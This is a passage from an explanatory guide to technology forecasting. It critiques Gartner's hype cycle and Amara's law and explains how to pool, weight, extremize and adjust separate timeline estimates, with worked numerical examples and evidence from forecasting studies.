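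The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work, combining Gartner's placements with its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half entered the trough, since 40% of a half is a fifth. The article gives cloud computing, solar power and social media as examples of technologies that spread without a collapse.

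These figures depend on Gartner's placements, which could bias them in either direction. One analyst said that less experienced colleagues tend to move their dots forward every year, sometimes without real evidence. This would make technologies seem to follow the curve more often than they do. On the other hand, technologies can disappear from the charts before anyone records how they ended, or first appear late. The blogger David Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, with no earlier peak. So "perhaps a fifth" is rough, but it would have to be very wrong for most technologies to follow the cycle.

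A more recent study measured hype differently, by the topics discussed most on Hacker News, a technology forum. According to State of AI's *Sequoia Spent the Summer Measuring 20 Years of Hype* (2026), Konstantine Buhler of the investment firm Sequoia ranked these topics for each of about 20 years and found that they rarely matched the most valuable companies founded in the same year. For example, Anthropic was founded in 2021, when cryptocurrency was a leading topic (Simnett, *Hype vs Category Leadership*, 2026). The study suggests that attention is a poor guide to which companies will become most valuable. It doesn't test whether expectations collapse and recover, so it provides no count to compare with The Economist's.

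### Fenn's defence

Fenn describes the chart as "a mirror held up to reality". She says she gave people a way to see booms and busts, which go back at least to the tulip and railway manias. Raskino similarly says in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* that Fenn noticed press coverage of new technologies tended to rise and fall, and that many of them disappeared for a year or two before coming back. Fenn also points to a colleague who used the chart in 1999 to predict the dotcom crash.

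The defence is fair about booms, since few people would deny that they happen. But the chart also shows a recovery, and a list of famous booms cannot establish how often a recovery follows. Fenn and Raskino's book relies on examples such as Amazon's share price, the Dutch tulip craze and the online bank ING Direct, according to Supply Chain Movement's *Mastering the Hype Cycle*. The tulip craze is an odd choice because it had a peak and a crash but no plateau of productivity.

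On its website, Gartner tells clients that the hype cycle gives a view of how a technology will evolve over time, which goes beyond describing the present. Its analysts also accept that their placements on the chart influence which technologies companies buy and investors fund.

### Why the curve gives no date

CMSWire's *Gartner Names 7 Hype Cycle Technologies* lists ten technologies that Gartner said in 2014 had reached the peak during the past year, including natural-language question answering, autonomous vehicles and consumer 3D printing. Question answering followed the curve well. It was entering the trough by 2016, according to Technology Decisions' *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype*, and it reached a mass audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, but home 3D printing had still not made a real comeback when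 The Economist did its count ten years after Gartner's list. A forecaster who knew in 2014 only that all three were at the peak could not have told which would recover, or when.

The horizontal axis doesn't help with timing, because each technology moves along it at its own speed. CIO Wiki says a full cycle can last from two years to two decades. Gartner therefore gives each technology a separate label showing its expected time to the plateau, as GovLoop's *Gartner's 2012 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* explains. Financial Advisor lists the labels: 0–2 years, 2–5 years, 5–10 years, more than 10 years, and "obsolete before plateau".

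The label is a forecast based on the analysts' judgement, not on the curve. A forecaster can treat it as one more expert opinion, with no stated probability, and check how such opinions have turned out. The early record includes at least one bad miss. Mullany notes, in an article published by Predictive Analytics World, that speech recognition looked almost ready on the 1995 chart but took decades longer to mature. Ten years later it was still among the 44 entries on the emerging technologies chart, according to Out-Law News' *Hyped technologies for 2005* (2005).

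The forecaster should therefore give the curve itself no weight when merging estimates. The counts by Mullany and The Economist are more useful because they provide a reference class. The Economist's figure suggests that a technology already in the trough has about a 60% chance of never recovering. This is probably a little high, since some technologies that had not recovered by 2024 still might.

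### Correcting inputs for enthusiasm

The hype cycle can still remind a forecaster to check the date of a piece of evidence and ask what its author wanted to be true. During the internet boom of the 1990s, according to The Economist, futurologists predicted that within a couple of years everyone would do all their shopping online. The market crashed in 2000 and 135 big internet companies failed. Online shopping became common, but a quarter of a century later people still buy most things in shops.

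A comparison with past durations would have shown that two years to universal use was hardly credible. In Gross and colleagues' data, the median technology took 18 years after reaching the market to get to 20% of its peak use. The forecaster could have kept the futurologists' view that online shopping would matter and taken the date from another source.

Enthusiasm at the peak of a hype cycle can distort both the forecast date and the probability of "never", so the forecaster needs to check each separately. When people predicted that everyone would have a 3D printer at home, their more serious mistake was leaving out the chance that most households would never want one, which a later date would not have fixed.

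For company announcements, the forecaster can check for hype by looking at the company's record of meeting its own dates, as with roadmaps. That record should include a period when the company was competing for excited investors, because keeping dates in quiet years is weak evidence that it will keep dates announced in a boom.

It helps to compare what the same experts forecast before and after attention surged, and to ask what they learned in between. If a working product or new test results explain the change, the later forecast is better. If only funding and press coverage have changed, the earlier one deserves more weight. Long experience does not fully protect experts from overestimating progress. One veteran Gartner analyst said it was human nature to think that the things you study are more advanced than they are.

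In an invented example of a trend driven by investment, a measure of performance has to rise tenfold to reach the threshold, so its natural logarithm has to rise by ln(10) ≈ 2.3. The logarithm is growing by 0.40 a year, and the forecaster thinks that 0.25 of this comes from growth in spending and 0.15 from everything else. If spending stops growing, progress slows to 0.15 a year.

| When spending stops growing | Years until the threshold |
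|---|---|
| Not before the threshold | 5.8 |
| After four years | 8.7 |
| After two years | 12.0 |
| Now | 15.4 |

The forecaster gives each row a probability, as with the uncertain ceilings of a diffusion curve. The hardest part is splitting the growth rate, which requires a period or a comparable technology in which spending grew more slowly. The correction applies only to trends whose whole record falls within a boom. A record of several decades probably includes a few slumps in spending, so correcting it would count them twice.

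Enthusiasm can also make an event happen sooner. Britain's railway mania ended in a crash, but companies used the money they had raised to build the lines. In the 1990s, telecoms firms laid cables that the internet later used. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) points to research on how expectations help shape what happens. So a forecaster who notices hype should ask how the money is being spent. Spending on cables that will outlast the companies laying them is a reason to forecast an earlier date, but spending on advertising probably isn't.

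Pessimism can also mislead. Kovanovic (2024) wrote in *The AI hype is ending*, published in August, that generative AI had been following Gartner's curve. The Economist's article that year reported that the share of American firms using AI to produce goods and services had slipped from 5.4% to 5.1%. But the share measured by the Census Bureau's new, broader question later grew, and the time horizons METR measured grew faster from 2024 on than before. Slowing down every AI trend in 2024 because the mood had turned would have done little to improve a forecast.

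Forecasters should apply any correction for hype, in either direction, to the input itself and record it. Otherwise they can easily cite the same hype again later as a reason to move the merged estimate.

### Amara's law

People often quote the hype cycle together with Amara's law, Roy Amara's saying that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Lin (2024), in *Amara's Law and Its Place in the Future of Tech*, illustrates the law with the internet, electric cars, virtual reality and generative AI. The internet is a good example, but virtual reality is a weaker one, because by Lin's account people in the 1980s hoped one day to live in completely virtual worlds, and the technology has not exceeded that hope.

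A direct test would collect forecasts of measurable effects made, say, five and twenty years ahead, and check whether the five-year forecasts were too high and the twenty-year forecasts too low. The law has no cutoff between the short run and the long run, so the tester would have to choose both horizons beforehand. Without such a test, the evidence is only indirect.

Some of the evidence supports the claim that people expect too much in the short run. The processor industry's speed projections were far too high after 2001, managers tend to overestimate the market for products they have worked on, and the futurologists were wrong about shopping. But people also miss things that are about to become important. A Gartner analyst could not remember whether the company, or anyone else, had recognised how much smartphones would matter.

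The claim about the long run has less support. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast. The law predicts the opposite, but those forecasts came from a formula and not from people's expectations. The Economist's count is also evidence against the law if people expected wide use of the technologies that never left the trough, because they would then have overestimated the long run too.

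Applying Amara's law to a timeline estimate would mean lowering the curve in the early years and raising it in the later ones. Lowering the early part is reasonable when the dates come from enthusiasts. Raising the later part needs evidence about the particular technology, such as falling costs or growing use. Failed early hopes are not enough, because a forecaster relying on them would have become more confident about home 3D printers as people lost interest in them.

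## Merging the separate estimates into one distribution

After using the five methods, a forecaster usually has three or four curves, since the hype cycle does not produce one. Pooling combines them into a single timeline estimate. The arithmetic is easy, but two common ways of averaging the same curves can give very different odds for the next ten years.

### Leaving out answers to other questions

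A curve belongs in the pool only if it is for the same event, threshold and stage as the question. Suppose the question is when AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander's curve is for an earlier stage, when AI could do 90% of them. A forecaster can convert it by adding a distribution for the time between capability and use. If that distribution is little more than a guess, the converted curve is too, even if the original data are good. In that case the forecaster should leave it out.

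A legal limit on how early the event can happen should apply to every curve. If no regulator can approve a product before 2029, each curve should have almost no probability before then. If a forecaster instead entered "not before 2029" as one of five equally weighted methods, the combined distribution would keep four-fifths of the average pre-2029 probability from the other four.

### Three ways to average

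The linear pool averages probabilities. For each date *t*,

F(*t*) = *w*₁F₁(*t*) + *w*₂F₂(*t*) + …,

where the weights *w* add up to one. Quantile averaging averages dates instead, so the pooled median is the average of the medians, the pooled 90% point is the average of the 90% points, and so on. The logarithmic pool works year by year. It raises each method's probability for a given year to the power of that method's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales all the years to add up to one. According to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, the linear and logarithmic pools are the most widely used rules for combining people's probabilities.

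Suppose that a trend extrapolation gives a normal distribution with a mean of 2032, a reference class gives one with a mean of 2045, and both have a standard deviation of 4 years. With equal weights, the results are:

| Event has happened by | Trend | Reference class | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 31% | 0% | 15% | 2% |
| 2035 | 77% | 1% | 39% | 19% |
| 2040 | 98% | 11% | 54% | 65% |
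| 2045 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 2050 | 100% | 89% | 95% | 100% |

Both pooled distributions have a mean in the middle of 2038. The linear pool keeps a peak near each method's date. Its variance is the average of the two variances plus the variance of the two means, or 16 + 6.5² = 58.25, so its standard deviation is about 7.6 years. Quantile averaging produces a single peak and keeps the standard deviation at 4 years. It puts 68% of the probability between mid-2034 and mid-2042, although each method alone puts only 26% there.

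Cooke (2022) points out in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the width of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the methods' estimates are. If the reference class had a mean of 2065 instead of 2045, quantile averaging would still give a standard deviation of 4 years, while the linear pool's would rise to 17 years. It seems odd that, under quantile averaging, a disagreement of about 33 years between two methods doesn't make the forecaster any less sure.

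The logarithmic pool gives the same result as quantile averaging here, but only because the two methods' distributions are equally wide. If the trend had a standard deviation of 2 years and the reference class one of 6, quantile averaging would still give a mean of 2038.5 and a standard deviation of 4. The logarithmic pool would have a mean of 2033.3 and a standard deviation of 2.7, because it favours the narrower distribution even when the weights are equal. If any method assigns zero probability to a year, the pool does too, regardless of the other methods' estimates. The pool's main attraction is that updating each method on new evidence before pooling gives the same answer as updating the pool afterwards.

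An equally weighted linear pool averages the chances of "never" directly, so a method that gives 10% and one that gives 30% combine to 20%. Quantile averaging doesn't work here, because a cumulative curve that levels off at 70% has no 80% point to average. The forecaster has to average the dates on the assumption that the event happens, pool the chances of "never" separately, and then multiply the averaged distribution by the pooled chance that the event happens.

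### When each rule is right

A method is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved that a linear pool of calibrated methods is too wide unless the methods always agree. They also tested linear pooling on eight forecasts of the maximum temperature two days ahead at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, fitting the weights on 500 days and scoring the result on 559 later ones. The linear pool scored better than any single forecast but was too wide. Narrowing each forecast to about 77% of its width before averaging improved the score further.

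Most forecasts of technology aren't calibrated, though. When the components are too narrow, the linear pool's extra width corrects them, which Gneiting and Ranjan think helps explain its success in practice. Cooke found supporting evidence in 49 studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for 580 quantities whose true values were known. Only 26% of the experts passed a standard statistical test of whether the truth fell inside their ranges as often as it should. The equal-weight linear pool failed the test in 2 of the 49 studies, and quantile averaging failed it in 28.

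The best evidence for quantile averaging comes from economics. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared the two rules on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They showed that the quantile average always has the lower variance, and it also forecast better on these data. This may differ from Cooke's result because the experts disagreed for different reasons. Economists forecasting next year's inflation see much the same data and probably differ mostly through small errors of judgement, which averaging the dates or values removes. Ice-sheet experts who disagree may instead hold different theories.

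The linear pool is therefore the better default for technology dates. When a trend and a reference class give estimates 13 years apart, they usually reflect different assumptions about what will happen, and the two peaks in the pooled distribution accurately show that disagreement. Quantile averaging makes sense for near-duplicates, such as three analysts' fits to the same price series. A forecaster can average those first, then combine the result with the other methods in a linear pool.

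Narrowing the components, as in the temperature forecasts, would make little difference in the example. Multiplying both standard deviations by the factor of 0.77 reduces the pool's only from 7.6 years to 7.2, because most of its width comes from the disagreement between the components. The forecaster would also need past cases to estimate the factor. Gneiting and Ranjan say that the plain linear pool may be the best choice when data are scarce.

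One outlying method can still shift a linear pool a lot. Suppose five methods put the chance of the event by 2035 at 5%, 20%, 30%, 35% and 80%. The average is 34%. Dropping the highest and lowest values at each date gives 28%, and taking the median gives 30%. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which pooled projections from several teams, tried this kind of trimming to narrow its ranges, according to *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median is better calibrated than the average when the experts are independent and well calibrated, but these conditions are hard for technology forecasts to meet. Trimming can also discard the one method that uses different information, so a forecaster should find out why a method is an outlier before trimming it.

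### How much combining helps

Averaging reduces error because forecasts often miss on opposite sides of the truth. If the event in the example happens in 2036, the trend's central date is four years early and the reference class's is nine years late, but their average is only two and a half years late. For squared errors there is an exact rule:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

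Here the average squared error of the two methods is (16 + 81)/2 = 48.5, and the variance of their dates is 42.25. The difference, 6.25 or 2.5², is the squared error of the average date. Because variance is never negative, this error can never exceed the methods' average squared error. The average date can still miss by more than the best method does. If the event happens in 2031, for example, the trend misses by one year and the average by seven and a half.

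In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) reviewed more than 200 publications and described as "virtually unanimous" the finding that combining forecasts made them more accurate, whether they came from people or statistical models. In *Combining Forecasts*, Armstrong (2001) reported that, across 30 comparisons, an equal-weight average had errors 12.5% smaller than those of its typical component, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%. The 12.5% figure is rough because it mixes several measures of error, and it doesn't compare the average with its best component.

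Some of the studies that Armstrong describes are closer to technology forecasting:

- Meade and Islam tested seven methods of technological forecasting on 47 data sets. The combined forecast was more accurate than the model that had fitted the past best in 77% of cases.
- Schnaars combined seven extrapolations for 103 consumer products. The average error five years ahead fell from 45.8% to 38.3%.
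- Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick asked 26 judges to predict events in the social and natural sciences. The judges were wrong 47% of the time on average, and their combined forecasts 34% of the time.

The M4 competition of 2018 tested 61 methods on 100,000 data series. According to its organisers, 12 of the 17 most accurate were combinations, mostly of statistical methods.

Averaging different kinds of forecasts can reduce error more than averaging similar ones. In a study of company earnings by Lobo and Nair, also in Armstrong's review, averaging two sets of analysts' forecasts cut the error by 0.6%, and averaging two extrapolations cut it by 2.1%. Averaging one of each kind cut it by 5.2%. This supports mixing trends, reference classes and diffusion curves rather than adding a fourth way of fitting the same trend. Armstrong recommends using at least five methods where possible, since most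 of the gain comes from about the first five.

Nearly all this evidence concerns forecasts of quantities over the next few months or years. The longest horizon stated in Armstrong's table is six years, and hardly any of the forecasts were of dates. The gains from combining tended to grow with the forecast horizon. In one set of monthly forecasts, combining two methods cut the error by 4.1% at nine months and by 10.1% at eighteen. That is encouraging, but eighteen months is much shorter than the horizon of a forecast that extends to 2045.

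### Why equal weights are hard to beat

If one method is more accurate, it ought to get more weight. Bates and Granger, whose 1969 paper Clemen counts among the founding works of the field, treated this as a problem with an exact solution. If two unbiased methods have errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of *r*, the weight on method 1 that minimises the variance of the combined error is

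*w*₁ = (σ₂² − *r*σ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂).

For example, suppose that the trend's error has a standard deviation of 4 years, the reference class's error has a standard deviation of 5 years, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The best weight on the trend is then 13/17, or 76%, which gives the combined error a standard deviation of 3.9 years, compared with 4.0 for equal weights. But if the forecaster has mixed up which method is better and gives the 76% to the reference class, the standard deviation rises to 4.5 years. Compared with equal weights, the best weights reduce the standard deviation much less than the swapped weights increase it, so the forecaster needs to know quite a lot about past errors before unequal weights are worth using.

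That knowledge is often missing even when forecasts are made frequently. MacLaughlin ranked 12 American economic forecasting services by accuracy, and those that ranked higher in 1971 tended to rank lower in 1972. For a one-off technology, there may be no past forecast errors to measure.

Good records of past accuracy help in setting the weights. Lobo weighted analysts' and statistical forecasts of company earnings by their past accuracy and got an average error of 52.8%, against 56% with equal weights. In a study of rainfall and runoff in 11 regions, equal weights cut the error by 9.4%, and weights based on past accuracy cut it by 14.6%. In Cooke's 49 expert studies, weighting the experts by their performance did best in 40, though he tested the weights on the same questions he had used to set them, which makes them look better than they would on new questions. Armstrong suggests averaging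 weights based on past performance with equal weights.

Judgement is a weaker basis for weights. In a laboratory experiment by Fischer and Harvey, people who weighted four forecasters themselves did worse than equal weights when they got poor feedback on the forecasters' accuracy, and better when the feedback was good. Anyone forecasting a date twenty years away is in the position of those who got poor feedback. Armstrong also advises choosing the weights before looking at the forecasts when people feel strongly about the subject, because they otherwise tend to put all the weight on the answer they already believe.

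### Methods that share their errors

The gain from averaging depends on the errors being different, and they rarely are. Armstrong notes that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly. If *n* methods have equally large errors with variance *s*², and every pair correlates at *r*, the variance of their average is

*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

An average of *k* independent methods would have a variance of *s*²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of methods, which is how many independent methods would be worth as much as the correlated ones:

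*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five methods whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones.

| Methods used | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging even a thousand methods would reduce error less than averaging two independent ones. Adding one method that uses different data helps more than adding five that reuse the same data. Armstrong's average reduction of 12.5% in the typical error is also consistent with heavy overlap, since five methods whose errors correlated at 0.7 would produce about the same reduction.

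Overlap also makes agreement misleading. Suppose all five methods rely on the same forecast of investment, and errors in that forecast shift every date by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 4 years. Each method also has a separate error with a standard deviation of 3 years. The dates will scatter with a standard deviation of only about 3 years, because the shared error moves them all together. Averaging reduces the separate errors to 1.3 years but does not reduce the shared error, so the average date has an error of about 4.2 years. A forecaster who judged the error from the scatter alone would expect 1.3 years, less than a third of the true figure.

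The forecaster should list what each method relies on before counting how many agree. Two extrapolations of the same price series, one by Moore's law and one by Wright's law, are close to a single method. Two of the eight temperature forecasts were a similar pair, because both took their starting conditions from the same American agency, the National Centers for Environmental Prediction. When Gneiting and Ranjan fitted the weights, the better of the two got the highest weight of all eight and the other got none.

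They had 500 days of data to learn that from. A technology forecaster has to set the weights by hand, by grouping related methods and dividing the weight between the groups first. For example, if two versions of a trend put the chance of the event by 2035 at 70% and a reference class puts it at 20%, weighting all three equally gives 53%, while splitting the weight equally between the trend group and the reference class gives 45%.

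This is compatible with Clemen's report that, in two large studies, it was usually better to ignore correlations when calculating weights. Those studies concerned correlations estimated from limited data, which make the weights unstable. Seeing that two methods use the same price series doesn't require estimating a correlation.

The linear pool is fairly safe against false agreement, because pooling five identical curves returns the same curve, not a narrower one. False agreement is more dangerous when someone treats agreement as a reason to be more confident.

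### Pushing the pooled probability further

Agreement between forecasters is sometimes a reason to be more confident than any of them is alone. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two forecasters each have a separate piece of evidence that raises the chance to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled probability further from 50%. If both forecasters had the same piece of evidence, 70% would already be right, and extremizing would count that evidence twice.

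Moving the average away from 50%, as the adjustment is usually described, can also shift it in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters start at 10%, and separate pieces of evidence raise each of them to 30%. The correct combined probability is 62%, but moving their 30% average away from 50% would lower it. Whoever combines the forecasts has to start from what everyone believed before the separate evidence came in, and with technology dates people often disagree about that starting point.

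Gneiting and Ranjan studied the beta-transformed linear pool, which extremizes a whole curve. It passes the linear pool's probability for each date through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters. When both are 1, nothing changes. For the temperature forecasts, the best value of both was 1.47. When both are 1.5, a pooled 10% becomes 5%, 20% becomes 14%, and 90% becomes 95%, while 50% stays the same. The median date therefore doesn't change, and the range around it narrows. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the same formula to forecasts of when something will happen, but it too estimates the parameters from past cases.

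Extremizing is justified when each method is calibrated, the methods use different information, and there is a track record from which to estimate how much to extremize. Technology forecasts usually meet none of these conditions. Their ranges tend to be too narrow and their sources overlap, so the forecaster should normally leave the pooled distribution unchanged.

### When none of the methods is right

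A statistician might object to choosing weights at all, since Bayesian model averaging derives them from probability theory. The forecaster assigns each model a starting probability of being the true one, multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that model, and rescales the products into weights that sum to one.

The procedure assumes that one of the models is true, which causes problems when none of them is. Suppose two models start with equal weight and both are somewhat wrong, but each new observation is 1.2 times as likely under model A as under model B. Model A has 86% of the weight after ten observations and 99.6% after thirty. The procedure has correctly identified the better model, but has also made the forecaster almost certain of a model that is wrong.

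A reader's comment under *Model Combination and Adjustment* summarises a paper by Monteith and colleagues (2011) on improving Bayesian model averaging. In practice, that method tends to do worse than cruder techniques that train many models and combine their votes. Monteith and colleagues applied the Bayesian calculation to mixtures of models instead of single models. A forecaster might compare method A alone, method B alone, and blends with 25%, 50% and 75% of A, then weight each option by how well it accounts for the data. If a blend does best, more data will increase its weight. In their tests, this Bayesian model combination beat both ordinary model averaging and the cruder techniques.

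One way more than one model could be correct is if the date depends on two processes at once, such as falling costs and slow regulation, and each model describes only one of them. But if a single model is true, a forecaster who allows for blends of models will take longer to settle on it.

Neither calculation is available in most technology forecasts, because a trend model and a reference class don't predict the same data and so can't compete on it. But the difference affects how people should read the weights. A weight of 50% on the trend need not mean a 50% chance that the trend is the whole story. (Weather forecasters also use the name Bayesian model averaging for a weighted average with a fitted common width. In Gneiting and Ranjan's temperature test, that did almost exactly as well as their own narrowed pool.)

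### Kokotajlo's objection

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticizes choosing weights by intuition. He had noticed people doing this to combine some outside views with, if they felt expert enough, some inside views in a weighted sum, and he admits to having done it himself. He thinks this is neither what Tetlock advises nor what forecasting tournaments have shown to work.

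Kokotajlo's wider complaint is that the evidence for the outside view was evidence for reference classes, but people now use the label for trend extrapolation, expert surveys, corrections for bias and even the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. An average of these approaches, with intuitive weights, can then be mistaken for a tested method. He doesn't object to any of the approaches, or to using several of them, but wants people to name the one they are using.

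The readers who replied mostly defended the vocabulary. One said that people misuse many useful words, such as "truth", and that the distinction had often improved their own predictions. Another said that looking for patterns really does differ from reasoning about mechanisms, but that this doesn't make the patterns more scientific. Kokotajlo agreed that it was very sensible to ask what someone means by the term, which was a milder version of his advice, but he stood by the original. Nobody in the exchange defended choosing weights by intuition.

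The evidence largely supports him on that point, since Fischer and Harvey's subjects did worse than equal weights when they lacked good feedback. Combining still works with equal weights, and the evidence doesn't count against weights that follow a rule. Forecasters still use intuition to decide which methods to include and how to group them, but they can write those decisions down before seeing the dates and leave any argument specific to the case for a separate adjustment afterwards.

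The weights can matter a good deal when the methods disagree. In the example with means of 2032 and 2045, equal weights give the linear pool a median of mid-2038. Shifting 15 percentage points of weight from the reference class to the trend brings the median forward to late 2034, because little probability lies between the two peaks. A forecaster who prefers unequal weights should also publish the equal-weight curve, so readers can see how much the weights affect the date.

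## Adjusting the merged estimate with specific arguments

A pooled distribution omits any fact that none of its methods used. For example, a regulator may have just banned the leading design, or a laboratory may have found a way around the main obstacle. Forecasters can adjust the estimate to include such facts, but they need rules for doing so, because an adjustment also lets them move the date to the one they wanted.

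### Which arguments to admit

An argument should change the estimate only if it names a mechanism, the pooled methods do not already reflect it, and the forecaster would have accepted an equally good argument in the opposite direction.

A mechanism is a process that would make the event happen earlier or later. For example, the only factory that makes a key component may have burned down, and someone can estimate how long rebuilding will take. A feeling that "this technology is different" is not a mechanism, and neither is a story fitted to the facts afterwards. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) repeats an example of such a story from the writer Nassim Taleb. One day in December 2003, after the capture of Saddam Hussein, the price of US government bonds rose, then fell half an hour later. Bloomberg's news channel used the capture to explain both movements,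 but an explanation that fits a rise and a fall equally well is no reason to expect either.

Double counting, where an argument is used to adjust an estimate that already includes it, is harder to spot. For example, if heavy investment produced the progress in a trend, that investment is no reason to make the trend's date earlier. Similarly, a reference class of past durations already includes ordinary delays, so they are no reason to make its date later. The forecaster can check whether each method would have given a different date if the fact behind the argument had been otherwise. If so, the method already includes at least part of the argument. If only some of the methods include it, the forecaster should adjust the others for it and pool the estimates again.

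A forecaster can check for bias by reversing the argument. Suppose a government doubles its research budget and the forecaster moves the estimated date two years earlier. The forecaster can then ask whether they would have moved it later by a similar amount if the government had halved the budget. If they would have dismissed the cut because money wasn't what limited progress, they should dismiss the increase too.

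### Turning an argument into odds

Suppose that the pool gives a 45% chance of the event by 2035, and the forecaster then learns that a developer has started building a pilot plant. The forecaster estimates that such a plant would exist by now in 60% of the futures where the event happens by 2035, and in 30% of the others. The evidence is therefore twice as likely if the event comes early, and the odds double:

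45/55 × 2 = 90/55, or a probability of 62%.

If there is an even chance that the pool already includes this evidence, the estimate is about 53%, halfway between 45% and 62%. A forecaster who is unsure about double counting can therefore make part of the adjustment.

To adjust the whole curve, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each year up to 2035 by 62/45, and the probability of each later year, and of "never", by 38/55. This leaves an artificial step at the end of 2035. A ratio that declines gradually from year to year avoids the step but takes more judgement to set.

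Weak evidence is hardly worth adjusting the estimate for. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises a 45% estimate to just under 50%, and few people can tell a ratio of 1.2 from 1. Several weak arguments can add up, but only if they are independent. If the estimate already accounts for the pilot plant, a newspaper article about the plant adds no further evidence.

### Moving an expert's date towards the average

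Experts usually offer a date, not a ratio. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that they published as an article in 1979, explain how to apply the correction towards the class average that Theising describes. The expert chooses a reference class, estimates the average and spread of its outcomes, and makes an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The expert then judges how well such details predict outcomes, and uses that judgement to correct the estimate:

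corrected estimate = class average + *ρ* × (intuitive estimate − class average).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between such predictions and outcomes. The expert should give the class average if *ρ* is zero, because the details then have no predictive value, and keep the intuitive estimate if *ρ* is one.

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. He has no record of past predictions, so he estimates how often he could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more. He thinks 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky double that share and subtract one, which gives 0.6 as a crude value for *ρ*, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. (For quantities that follow a bell curve, ordering 80% of pairs correctly implies a correlation of about 0.8, so the crude value pulls the estimate too far towards the average.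 But people also tend to overrate their own foresight, which works in the other direction.)

The same correlation determines the width of the expert's range, which should be the class's width multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*²). For a technology, the pooled distribution can replace the class. In the table, the pool's mean is 2041, and an engineer who knows the project well estimates 2031.

| Pairs of projects the engineer could put in the right order | *ρ* | Corrected date | Width of range, compared with the pool's |
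|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2041 | 100% |
| 65% | 0.3 | 2038 | 95% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2035 | 80% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2032 | 44% |

Modest inside knowledge justifies moving the date by a few years, but it adds hardly any confidence to the estimate. The formulas assume a roughly bell-shaped distribution. If the pooled distribution has two separate peaks, the corrected date may fall in the gap between them, so it is better to express the engineer's reasons as odds.

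Kahneman and Tversky expect experts to object that corrected estimates will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases as exceptional. That is a good answer when the goal is to estimate a central date, but someone who would be badly harmed if the event came early should look at the early part of the distribution instead.

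They acknowledge that the method has limits because some problems are essentially unique, with few or no relevant past outcomes. One of their examples is predicting the date by which somebody will find an effective cure for leukaemia. They suggest that experts can sometimes find a reference class by predicting a different quantity, such as a project's percentage cost overrun instead of its cost. They say that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures.

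### What adjustments did to company forecasts

The largest body of evidence on adjustments comes from sales forecasts that software produces and staff then change. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, which were a drug maker, a food maker, a household products maker and a retailer. Adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate, and raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

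An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), reports that staff at the three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts.

| Adjustment by manufacturers | Number | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 47% | 27% | 21% | 16% |

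Upward adjustments slightly reduced the median error, but some were so inaccurate that they raised the average error. Upward and downward adjustments together reduced the average error by only 3.6 percentage points. About a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, meaning that sales came in below the software's forecast.

Staff who made larger changes picked the right direction more often. Among upward changes, the larger half were in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half 55%. Among downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think people make a big change only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. The results support skipping small adjustments, but if this explanation is right, enlarging a weakly supported one would not help.

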